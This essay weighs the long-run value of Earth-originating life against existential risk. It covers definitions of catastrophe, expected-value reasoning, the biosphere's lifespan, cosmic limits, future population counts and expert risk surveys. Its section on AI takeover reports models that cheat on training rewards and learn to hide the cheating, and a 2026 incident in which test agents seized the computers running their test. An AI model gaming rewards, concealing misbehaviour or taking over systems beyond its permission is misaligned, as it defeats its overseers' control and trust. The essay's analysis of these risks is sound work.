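# The Long-Run Prospects of Earth-Originating Life, and How to Weigh Existential Risk Against Them

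## What the question asks

Earth-originating life means all life descended from life on Earth, together with any minds it creates. Those may come to include digital minds, which would run on computer hardware and might matter morally. How well we can expect the long future of this life to go depends on how long it could last, how likely it is to end early, and whether the time before it ends would be good. Another problem is how to weigh a chance of something very good against a chance of losing it. These questions belong to moral philosophy, decision theory and the study of catastrophic risk.

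Much of the modern debate starts from a comparison that Derek Parfit (1984) drew in *Reasons and Persons* between three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit thought most people would see the greater difference between the first two. He believed the difference between the last two was very much greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. Extinction could therefore cut off almost all of civilisation's possible history.

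Parfit expected classical utilitarians to agree with him, because they judge outcomes by the sum of happiness and nearly all of the possible happiness lies ahead. He also expected agreement from people who care little about that sum but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, since the highest achievements in these would also come later. But the comparison with a day measures only the length of the lost history. If those billion years would be miserable, the argument would favour extinction.

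The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this class of dangers in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. The definition excludes disasters that humanity could recover from, however terrible, such as his example of a Nazi-style Reich that lasted for a decade.

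### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Bostrom reworded the definition in 2013, and most later writers start from that version. An existential catastrophe is either the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that began on Earth, or a drastic and permanent loss of that life's potential to develop in desirable ways.

An existential catastrophe does not require extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and nobody survives. Most of the damage came before the eruption, when the regime ended any prospect of a better future. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, lists two kinds of existential catastrophe besides extinction: a collapse from which civilisation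 never recovers, and a dystopia that nobody can escape.

Extinction is also not sufficient for an existential catastrophe. If *Homo sapiens* evolved into a different species, the human species would have died out, but Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that this is no cause for concern in itself, provided that the successors are intelligent and sentient as humans are. The word "premature" matters for a similar reason. The universe will eventually become unable to support life, and if humanity lasted until then, its end would not be a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision.

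### Better than what?

People who call the prospects good may have any of three comparisons in mind. Some compare the whole of history, past and future, with a universe in which nothing of value or disvalue ever existed. Schopenhauer thought a lifeless Earth would have been much better. Parfit (2011), in *On what matters*, was inclined to think the past had been worth it, at least in the utilitarian sense that it held more happiness than suffering. Others take the past as given and ask whether humanity's carrying on would be better than its dying out soon. The third and most demanding comparison is with the best feasible future.

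These can give different answers. If the past is worth −10 on some scale of value and the future of a surviving humanity is worth +5, history as a whole comes to −5, which is worse than nothing. Yet dying out now would leave the total at −10, so survival is still better. If the signs were reversed, history as a whole would be worth having, but the rest of it would not. A future can also be much better than extinction and still fall far short of what was possible. In *Introducing Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) describes a "common-sense utopia", a society like today's with its worst flaws gone and plenty of whatever people now want. He thinks its improvement over the present world might be slight compared with what the best feasible futures would offer.

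For anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction, the relevant comparison is with early extinction. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, compares two possible histories that share the actual past, one in which humanity is extinct by some date and one in which it is not. The value of the future is how much better or worse the history with survival is than the one with extinction.

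Survival here means survival up to the date. After that humanity takes its chances, so the date can be fairly close and the expected future still very long. Mogensen sees reasons to choose a close one. People have more control over survival in the near term, and a near date avoids some hard cases about who counts as human. (If no human organisms remain, but billions of minds scanned from human brains live on in computers, has humanity died out?)

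The answer also depends on how one imagines the history in which humanity survives. Mogensen borrows an example from the philosophy of death, in which a young woman steps off the kerb without looking and a bus kills her. The sensible way to judge what she lost is to compare her death with a life in which the crash never happened. If we instead imagined that the crash had left her badly injured and she had died a few weeks later, we would absurdly conclude that she lost very little. Similarly, a pandemic that kills everyone should be compared with a world without that pandemic, not with a ruined world that has a few survivors. This approach suits climate change poorly, because some of the warming has already happened and is therefore part of both histories.

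The two histories differ only in whether humans survive, but every being that matters morally counts in comparing them, including animals and digital minds. Animals could still live in the history without humans. An engineered pandemic, for example, would be unlikely to wipe out animals distantly related to humans, and their lives, good or bad, would go on. Some writers Mogensen cites think human extinction might be desirable because of what people do to animals.

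Ranking the two histories requires an axiology, a theory of which outcomes are better than which. An axiology is only part of morality, so someone can hold that survival would be better and also that some ways of securing it are wrong. Much of the argument depends on lifetime welfare, meaning how good a whole life is for the one who lives it. The scale has a zero point that separates lives worth living from lives not worth living.

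Axiologies disagree most about people who may never exist. Impersonal views count the good in those people's lives, while person-affecting views count only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. The two kinds of view compare Parfit's two wars differently. On an impersonal view that adds up welfare, the war that kills everyone is worse than the war that kills 99% because of all the lives that never begin, and if those lives would have been good, the loss is enormous. On a simple person-affecting view, it is worse mainly because the last 1% die, and the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%, as most people supposed.

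### Potential and expectation

Writing about the long future often describes what it could hold. Ord's book opens with "If all goes well, human history is just beginning", and the condition is deliberate, since Ord describes his subject as "potential, not prophecy". Parfit was just as guarded, writing that our descendants "might, I believe, make the future very good". Mogensen remarks that "might" is much weaker than "will". A pessimist can accept everything Ord says about humanity's potential and still expect humanity to waste it.

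Greaves gives a case in which potential, defined as the value of the best future still possible, fails to identify a catastrophe. A dictatorship takes over the world and is almost certain to last until humanity dies out, but there is around a 1% chance that someone overthrows it. The best future is still possible, so potential in this sense has not fallen, yet the takeover is plainly a catastrophe. Greaves also rejects defining potential as how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible course, since many of the worst scenarios are bad because people would not follow it.

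The dictatorship changes the probabilities, and expected value takes those into account. Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-four chance of £200, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of £50. One can use this calculation to describe a prospect without settling whether a rational person must always prefer the prospect with the higher expected value.

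### The chance of survival and the value of surviving

The expected value of the long future divides into two parts. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, a paper from the research organisation of that name, derives the division as follows. Either humanity survives this century or it does not, so the expected value is

P(survival) × average value given survival + P(no survival) × average value given no survival.

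Forethought measures value as the difference that Earth-originating intelligent life makes to the universe. If that life is gone, the difference is zero and the last term disappears:

**Expected value = chance of survival × average value given survival.**

On this scale, extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. In MacAskill's example, the chance of survival is 80%, and given survival, the future is on average 10% as good as the best feasible one. The expected value is therefore 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Raising the chance of survival to 90% raises the expected value to 0.09.

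That 10% is an average, and it can include very bad futures. Suppose for simplicity that survival leads either to a good future worth 0.3 or to a bad one worth −0.2, in which suffering outweighs everything else. The table shows what happens as the good future becomes less likely.

| Chance of the good future, given survival | Average value given survival | Expected value at 80% survival | Expected value at 90% survival |
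|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.045 |

In the bottom row the average is negative, so a better chance of survival makes the prospect worse. In the middle row it makes no difference. The two futures are the same in every row, and only their probabilities change. Forethought assumes that the average is positive, then argues that raising it deserves about as much priority as survival does. Without that assumption, anyone arguing for preventing extinction must first show that survival would be good on average.

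In this formula, "survival" means avoiding a future that is almost certain to be worth about zero, which Forethought defines as within a tenth of a percentage point of zero. A permanent dictatorship whose subjects live in misery is worth much less than zero, so it counts as survival and lowers the average, even though it is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. Subtracting an estimate of existential risk from 100% therefore doesn't always give the chance of survival.

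### Catastrophe as a loss of expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that wipes out a large fraction of the future's expected value. They do this to fill a gap in Bostrom's definition, which is unclear about a regime that takes over the world but leaves a slight chance of escape. If people later escape, the loss was not permanent, so it would be odd to say the takeover had destroyed humanity's potential. Yet the takeover is just what anyone worried about existential catastrophe would want to prevent, so it would also be odd to exclude it.

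Suppose the expected value of the future is 100, and then a regime takes over that people have a 5% chance of escaping. If the future under the regime is worth nothing, expected value drops to about 5. If escape later becomes impossible, it drops from 5 to 0, which by this definition is another existential catastrophe because most of the remaining value is lost. If people escape instead, it rises back towards 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a sudden great gain an existential eucatastrophe, after Tolkien's word for the unexpected happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. The origin of life on Earth was probably one. They call the chance of such a gain existential hope.

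The proposal has problems of its own. It is vague about how large a fraction counts as "large". Greaves thinks that something close to this definition may be the best available, and would accept either 90% or 50%. She also describes a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in torment and die without descendants, after which the world goes back to normal. The loss of expected value could match that from extinction, although the later future is unchanged. Excluding such a case requires restoring Bostrom's condition of permanence.

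The two definitions differ most if the average value given survival is negative. Under Bostrom's definition, early extinction is an existential catastrophe whatever the future would have been like. Under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's, it is one only if there was expected value to lose, and if the expected value was well below zero, extinction could even qualify as a eucatastrophe. Bostrom's definition therefore suits an inquiry in which it is still an open question whether the future would be good, because we can ask without contradiction whether a given existential catastrophe would be bad.

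## How long life could last and how much of it there could be

Parfit supposed that the Earth would stay habitable for at least another billion years. Recent climate studies mostly support him, and the newest put the figure at nearly two billion. Technology might keep the Earth habitable for much longer. The largest estimates of future population also depend on people, or their digital successors, settling far beyond the Earth.

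### How a brighter Sun ends life on Earth

The Sun brightens as it ages, because fusion makes its core denser and a denser core burns hydrogen faster. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) uses a formula in which the Sun is about 9% brighter in a billion years and 20% brighter in two billion.

For a long time the Earth can partly compensate for the brightening Sun. Carbon dioxide in the air dissolves in rain and reacts with silicate rock. Rivers wash the products into the sea, where they settle as carbonate. The carbonate eventually sinks into the mantle, and volcanoes return its carbon to the air. Rock weathers faster in a warm climate, so as the Sun brightens, more carbon dioxide leaves the air and the greenhouse effect weakens.

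Plants need that carbon dioxide, however. Most use a form of photosynthesis called C3, which on the usual assumption fails below about 150 parts per million (ppm), compared with roughly 400 today. C4 plants, such as maize and sugar cane, can survive on about 10 ppm. Once C4 plants starve too, the land animals that depend on plants die out. If weathering responds too weakly to the warming, plants die of heat instead.

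In most models, the Earth loses its oceans later. At an average surface temperature of about 77°C, water vapour rises so high that sunlight splits it and the hydrogen escapes to space. Evaporation and warming may also reinforce each other until no ocean remains. Without water, weathering stops removing carbon dioxide from the air, so volcanic emissions of the gas build up and the Earth comes to resemble Venus.

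In 1982, Lovelock and Whitfield estimated that the biosphere would last only another 100 million years, because they assumed it would end when C3 plants died out. Caldeira and Kasting included C4 plants in 1992 and estimated 900 million years, and most later estimates stayed near a billion. Franck and colleagues, for example, estimated in 2006 that it would end in 0.8 to 1.2 billion years because of heat. In *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere* (2021), Ozaki and Reinhard found that oxygen, which plants replenish, will stay above 1% of today's level for 1.08 ± 0.14 billion years and then drop sharply, probably before the oceans are lost.

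*Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) makes the case for a longer future. Most earlier studies assumed that weathering speeds up by a factor of about 2.7 for every 10 to 20°C of warming. Newer data suggest that this takes 30 to 40°C. Graham and colleagues also lowered the carbon dioxide limit to 2.9 ppm and raised the heat limit from 50 to 65°C. Their evidence for 65°C is a grass that can stay healthy through weeks of ten-hour days at that temperature if its roots host a certain fungus infected with a virus. In their model, struggling plants do less to break down rock, so carbon dioxide stops falling for a while and even recovers. Land plants then last another 1.6 to 1.86 billion years, until heat kills them. But the estimate ranges from 0.5 to 1.86 billion years across all the weathering assumptions they tried, so it depends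 heavily on the newer data. Ozaki and Reinhard used the older, stronger response, and their date for the loss of oxygen would probably be later with the weaker one.

*Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (Zhu, Graham and Abbot, 2025) added two complications. Strong seafloor weathering takes about 300 million years off the total and makes starvation the likely cause of death again. Random swings in volcanic output can shorten the total further. Fewer than 1% of simulations with small swings lost their plants within 800 million years, compared with 84% of those with the largest swings. The swing size that best fits the past billion years lies between these, and plants still die early in a sizable share of those simulations. Zhu and colleagues still consider more than a billion years likely. They note that volcanic output often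 falls almost to zero in the more variable runs, which later modelers may want to rule out.

Haqq-Misra and Wolf ran 29 simulations with a three-dimensional climate model and found that the simpler models used in earlier studies overestimate the warming. If weathering is strong enough to hold the temperature steady, carbon dioxide falls to 10 ppm in 1.35 billion years. Cacti and similar plants, which can recycle carbon dioxide from their own respiration, might survive until it falls to 1 ppm in 1.84 billion years, though Haqq-Misra and Wolf call this lower limit tentative. If carbon dioxide stays at today's level instead, the average temperature passes 50°C in 1.68 billion years and 65°C in 1.87 billion.

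All these studies base their limits on present-day plants. *White Paper on Phototrophic Biosignatures* (2026) recommends that future work also consider other chemical pathways for fixing carbon. It is also uncertain when the oceans will be lost. One three-dimensional model predicts that a runaway greenhouse effect will start in 1.1 billion years, which would kill the plants first, and another predicts that it will start in about 2.2 billion. According to *The Oxygen Valve on Hydrogen Escape Since the Great Oxidation Event* (2025), low oxygen might slow the loss of water because it could make the upper atmosphere colder and drier.

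People might not last as long as plants. With carbon dioxide at today's level, Haqq-Misra and Wolf's simulations give a global average temperature of about 28°C in a billion years and 36°C in 1.5 billion, compared with 15°C now. A billion years is therefore still a reasonable rough estimate of how long humans without special protection, or any species that might replace them, could last.

### What technology could add

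Our descendants would have hundreds of millions of years to prepare. Haqq-Misra and Wolf mention sunshades, reflective particles in the stratosphere, moving the Earth to a wider orbit, and removing mass from the Sun so that it burns more slowly.

People could also leave Earth for other stars. The Sun will swell into a red giant in about five billion years, but new stars will keep forming for roughly ten trillion. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, argues that dismissing such travel would be overconfident, since we sent the Voyager probes towards interstellar space with 1970s technology. That is fairly weak evidence, because reaching the nearest star at Voyager 1's speed would take more than 70,000 years. But Newberry adds that nuclear propulsion could reach a few per cent of the speed of light, which would cut the journey to a century or two. Digital minds would be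 easier to sustain on the way than human bodies.

None of this would let life continue forever. The 1999 paper *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* argues that eternal life for material beings is implausible in any universe, and that every civilisation in a universe whose expansion is accelerating will eventually end.

### How far anyone could go

Nothing travels faster than light, and the space between groups of galaxies is expanding ever faster. Light that leaves the Earth today will therefore never reach most of the galaxies we can see. The furthest it can get is

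**distance = ∫ c dt / a(t), from now into the unlimited future,**

where *c* is the speed of light and *a(t)* is the scale of space at time *t* compared with today. As *a(t)* grows, each further year of travel covers less of the distance between galaxies as they are now spaced, and the total approaches a limit. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the limit at 16.5 billion light years. We can see out to 46.4 billion, so the region we could affect is (16.5/46.4)³, or under 5%, of the visible volume.

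A spaceship travelling at half the speed of light could cover only half the distance that light could, and so reach an eighth of the volume. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) treats the limit on travel as a maximum distance that shrinks with every delay. Gravity holds our Local Group of galaxies together, but Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years even the nearest galaxies outside it will be out of reach.

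These limits assume that dark energy, the cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density. In March 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, a project that maps millions of galaxies, reported signs that dark energy has been weakening, but the evidence fell short of the usual standard for a discovery. If dark energy weakens and the expansion still accelerates, the boundary remains but lies further out. If the acceleration stops for good, the integral has no limit and light could eventually reach any galaxy, unless the universe collapses again, which would limit the time available. Ord accepts that his limits may fail without accelerating expansion. We can't tell from past measurements what dark energy will do over the next hundred billion years, so I would treat the figure of 16.5 billion light years as conditional on its density staying constant.

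### Counting future lives

The number of future lives is the number of people alive at once, multiplied by the number of years and divided by the length of a life. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom supposes that a billion people live on the Earth for a billion years. With lives of a century, that gives

**10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 10² years per life = 10¹⁶ lives,**

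or about 100,000 times as many as the 100 billion or so people who have lived so far.

Newberry estimates 10¹⁴ future lives on Earth, assuming 11 billion people per century for a million years. This is a larger population than Bostrom assumes, over a period a thousand times shorter. Bostrom calculated how many lives the Earth could support if humanity lasted as long as conditions allowed, whereas Newberry wanted an expected number and started from how long mammal species typically survive. Newberry thinks a million years is conservative even as an average, because human-made dangers can at worst cut humanity's remaining time to zero, while good protection against them could extend it towards a billion years.

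The table gives the larger estimates, with Bostrom's life-years converted into lives of a century.

| Where people live | Biological lives | Digital lives |
|---|---|---|
| Earth (Newberry) | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System (Newberry) | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way (Newberry) | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |
| Reachable universe (Newberry) | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁵⁴ |
| Reachable universe (Bostrom) | 10³² | 10⁵² |

Bostrom's method is easiest to follow in an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), which takes the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around our own, to contain 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people lived around each star, 10²³ people would be alive at once. For digital minds, the paper uses an estimate that computers powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and assumes that simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷. Each star could then run 10²⁵ minds at once, and the supercluster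 10³⁸.

By 2013 Bostrom was assuming far fewer biological people, a billion for every thousand stars. His total for the reachable universe still implies about 10¹⁶ inhabited planets, so settling them multiplies the Earth-only figure by 10¹⁶. Switching to digital minds multiplies the result by a further 10²⁰.

But much of that second jump doesn't depend on computers. Newberry estimates that the Sun could support about 2 × 10¹⁹ biological people if they used all its light as productively as life on Earth uses the small part that falls here. That is already 10¹³ times Bostrom's average for a star. The largest figures therefore depend mostly on how much of each star's energy is assumed to support minds, and how efficiently. Multiplying 2 × 10¹⁹ people by the Milky Way's 10¹¹ stars would give about 10³⁰ people at once, but Newberry's figure for the galaxy is only 10²⁵.

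Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, reproduce most of Newberry's table, including that figure, and use it to argue that the expected number of future lives is vast. The expected number is an average over scenarios of very different sizes, so it depends mostly on the largest scenario with a non-negligible probability. A 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way with biological people contributes 10³² lives, while a 50% chance of no future people only halves the total. According to a summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, they conclude that the expected number is at least 10²⁴. Because this is an average, the future could still be most likely to contain far fewer lives.

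### Reasons to doubt the large numbers

Some people think we will never reach the stars. Bertolami (2010), in *Cosmological thinking*, calls the distances "insurmountable obstacles" to exploring beyond our immediate cosmic neighbourhood, because physics appears to rule out faster-than-light travel and usable shortcuts through space. The novelist Kim Stanley Robinson has written that the stars exist "beyond human time, beyond human reach". *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation* (2015) quotes him and disagrees, but grants that settlement must be practical and affordable as well as physically possible.

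Newberry's scenarios already respect the speed of light and allow millions of years for the journeys, so that limit alone doesn't rule out space settlement. A better reason for doubt is that nobody has kept a community alive in space for generations without supplies from Earth. Greaves and MacAskill reply that there are no known scientific obstacles, and ask whether news of a civilisation spread across many solar systems would surprise you as much as winning the lottery. This reply counts against being nearly certain that settlement will never happen, but it gives little help in choosing between a chance of 1% and one of 50%. Other civilisations might also get there first, and Bostrom thinks this is harder to exclude the larger the region one considers.

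The figures for digital minds also depend on the assumption that such minds would be conscious or would matter morally for some other reason. Greaves and MacAskill say that leading theories in the philosophy of mind allow for digital consciousness. Newberry relies partly on surveys in which AI researchers predicted when machines would match human workers, but a machine could match human workers without being conscious.

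The doomsday argument is an objection to any estimate of a very large future population. If you treat yourself as a random member of all the humans who will ever live, you have only a one-in-*k* chance of being among the first 1/*k* of them. About 10¹¹ people have lived so far, so if there will be 10¹⁶ in total, we are among the first 0.001%, which looks suspicious. Newberry answers that a universe with more people also has more chances for you to exist, and on one way of reasoning this exactly cancels the effect. Philosophers dispute that reasoning too. Even if the doomsday argument works, it only supplies a starting probability, which we should then adjust using evidence about actual dangers.

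People might also choose to have fewer children. Greaves and MacAskill mention the conjecture that population could peak around 2100 and then decline indefinitely, however many people the Earth could support. Even the Earth-only figures would then be too high. If 11 billion people lived in one century and each later century had half as many as the one before, which is roughly what 1.7 children per woman would produce, the total would never exceed 22 billion, about a fifth of the number who have already lived. But the decline would last only if it continued in every group, because any group that kept having larger families would eventually make up most of the population.

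## Estimates of the chance of catastrophe

The larger population estimates also assume that no catastrophe ends human history early. How well we can estimate the chance of such a catastrophe depends on the hazard. Asteroids and volcanoes have threatened humans for as long as humans have existed, so our survival is evidence about how dangerous they are. Nuclear weapons are only about eighty years old, and engineered pathogens and advanced AI are newer still.

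### Natural hazards

Any list of natural hazards might leave one out. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, avoid this problem by working from the length of time that *Homo sapiens* has survived. They assume that all natural causes together produce a constant extinction rate of *μ* per year. The chance of surviving for *t* years is then

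**P(survival to *t*) = e^(−*μt*).**

Fossils indicate that our species is at least 200,000 years old. If the chance of extinction were 1 in 14,000 per year, humanity would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving that long, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 per year, the chance of surviving would have been one in ten. This is weaker evidence, but it gives 90% confidence that the true rate is lower if every rate seemed equally plausible beforehand. If we count from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago, a one-in-ten chance of survival corresponds to a rate of 1 in 870,000 per year. These three upper limits amount to a risk of about 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.01% per century.

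However, a species' survival record could be misleading, because only survivors can examine their own. If developing science always took a species 200,000 years, every species that dated its own fossils would find that it had survived at least that long, however dangerous its world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues model this effect by adding a step, such as developing language or writing, that our ancestors had to take before anyone could study the past.

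If that step can happen by chance at any time, the bias is small. Suppose extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and the step typically takes a million. Nearly every lineage then dies out before taking the step. The few that take it do so early, after about 1,000 years on average, so they have only a short record of survival. A long record like ours is therefore still strong evidence against such a high extinction rate. In this model, even the most extreme assumptions only loosen the limit from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

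The method fails if the step takes a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years, because early observers are then impossible. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. The limits also fit evidence less open to the bias. For example, *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years, and asteroids at least 5 km wide hit the Earth only about once in six million years.

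These limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk. A new natural disease can now spread by aeroplane, and nuclear war was impossible for almost all of the 200,000 years. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone, that crisis alone carried an extinction risk of at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest of the limits on natural risk for a whole year.

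### Ord's estimates

Human-made hazards have no comparable track record, so estimates of them rest largely on judgement. The best-known estimates, in Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. Ord gave 1 in 10 to unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours, and 1 in 30 to engineered pandemics. He gave 1 in 1,000 each to nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 10,000 to all natural hazards together. Most of the rest came from other human-made dangers, including unforeseen ones. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes that Ord meant these numbers to show only the right order of magnitude.

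In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord gave no new figures because none of the risks had changed enough to alter his rounded estimates. He said climate risk had fallen, since emissions were no longer heading for the worst path and climate scientists had narrowed the range of warming they expected from a given amount of carbon dioxide. He said nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine and the likelihood of a new arms race, though he knew of no established way a war with existing arsenals would cause extinction.

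He thought the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed. Scientists had produced several Covid vaccines within a year, when the previous record for any vaccine was ten years, but governments then spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. Language models had learned much about human values from their training text, but the problem of getting them to act on those values remained, and the largest technology companies had begun racing one another to develop AI.

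### What experts and forecasters expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. One question asked how likely future AI advances were, with no deadline, to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures.

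The Forecasting Research Institute has run several studies comparing experts with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 participants forecast many kinds of catastrophe and tried to persuade one another. For *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in 2023. Its newest figures come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed its standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

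The table gives median answers. A "catastrophe" here kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Study | Who answered | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment because of AI | None | 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | Experts | Extinction from any cause | 2100 | 6% |
| | Superforecasters | Extinction from any cause | 2100 | 1% |
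| | Experts | Catastrophe from any cause | 2100 | 20% |
| | Superforecasters | Catastrophe from any cause | 2100 | 9% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2023 | Worried group | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 20% |
| | Sceptical group | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI experts | Catastrophe from AI, if progress is slow | 2100 | 2% |
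| | AI experts | Catastrophe from AI, if progress is rapid | 2100 | 10% |
| | AI experts | Catastrophe from any cause, if AI progress is rapid | 2100 | 15% |

The 2026 figures depend on how capable AI is by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. An overall estimate would require a probability for each scenario. It would still not give the chance of extinction, since a disaster that kills 10% of humanity leaves billions alive.

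### Is an AI takeover likely?

Some people who work on AI safety now give much higher estimates over much shorter periods. According to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of a standard method for training AI from human feedback and a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

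In a takeover, as Christiano describes it in 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), AI systems with goals of their own would decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and nobody could stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. He would put the chance of a takeover at about one in two if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, but he hopes that more caution will make it much lower. He stressed that any such figure is a subjective opinion and doesn't come from a model. In September he had estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). The 15% figure is higher than Ord's for a whole century, though the two estimates are for slightly different events.

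Christiano's main reason is that current training rewards AI models for high scores, and some learn to get them by cheating. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to hide it better. He points to a 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running the test.

Other experts disagree. The AI researcher Gary Marcus accepts that AI could worsen cyberattacks and the threat from biological weapons but sees no credible way for it to cause extinction in the near term, as Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports. Extinction is also hard to cause by any means. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) observes that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children.

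In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) challenges an inference made in many arguments for the risk of AI takeover, that AI systems with many different goals will seek power because it is useful for almost any goal. He objects that agents usually care about several things at once. He could use more money, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. And most people who do seek power want only a modest amount. A takeover requires AI systems that want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

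Thorstad accepts that AI systems will often have goals that differ somewhat from what people intended, such as caring slightly too much about humans drinking green tea. But he sees little evidence that the differences will be extreme. Many of the standard examples of unintended goals involve very simple systems, such as one that was trained to open chests with keys but learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. He argues that language models understand their instructions too well to make such mistakes. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. He also argues that theorems about power-seeking do not establish the extreme power-seeking that a takeover requires.

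The GPT-4o test is fairly weak evidence, because a model can give the right moral answer in conversation and still behave badly when carrying out a task. The incident Christiano describes shows that serious misbehaviour is no longer confined to simple systems. But those agents were trying to get a good score and showed no ambition to rule, so Thorstad's main point still holds. That point leaves the probability of a takeover open, because the danger may not be small even if the leading arguments for it fall short.

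### Why the estimates differ so much

The two groups in the 2023 study were chosen because they disagreed, so the gap between 20% and 0.12% is larger than the usual difference between experts and forecasters. Still, a lack of discussion doesn't seem to explain the gap. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. By the end, the worried group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' had risen only from 0.10% to 0.12%.

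Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The sceptics distrusted arguments with many steps and reasoned from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group noted that large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived, and expected a more intelligent newcomer to be as dangerous to us. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, whether an advanced AI would find it hard to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

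The median estimates were much closer when they covered a thousand years and included outcomes such as a major fall in population or very low wellbeing, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. Much of the disagreement is therefore about when things could go wrong and which outcomes count.

Past accuracy has not settled who is right. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute checked the 38 questions from its 2022 tournament that already had answers. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. These results count against the sceptics' expectation of slow change. But across all the questions, the two groups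 were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much long-term risk they expected.

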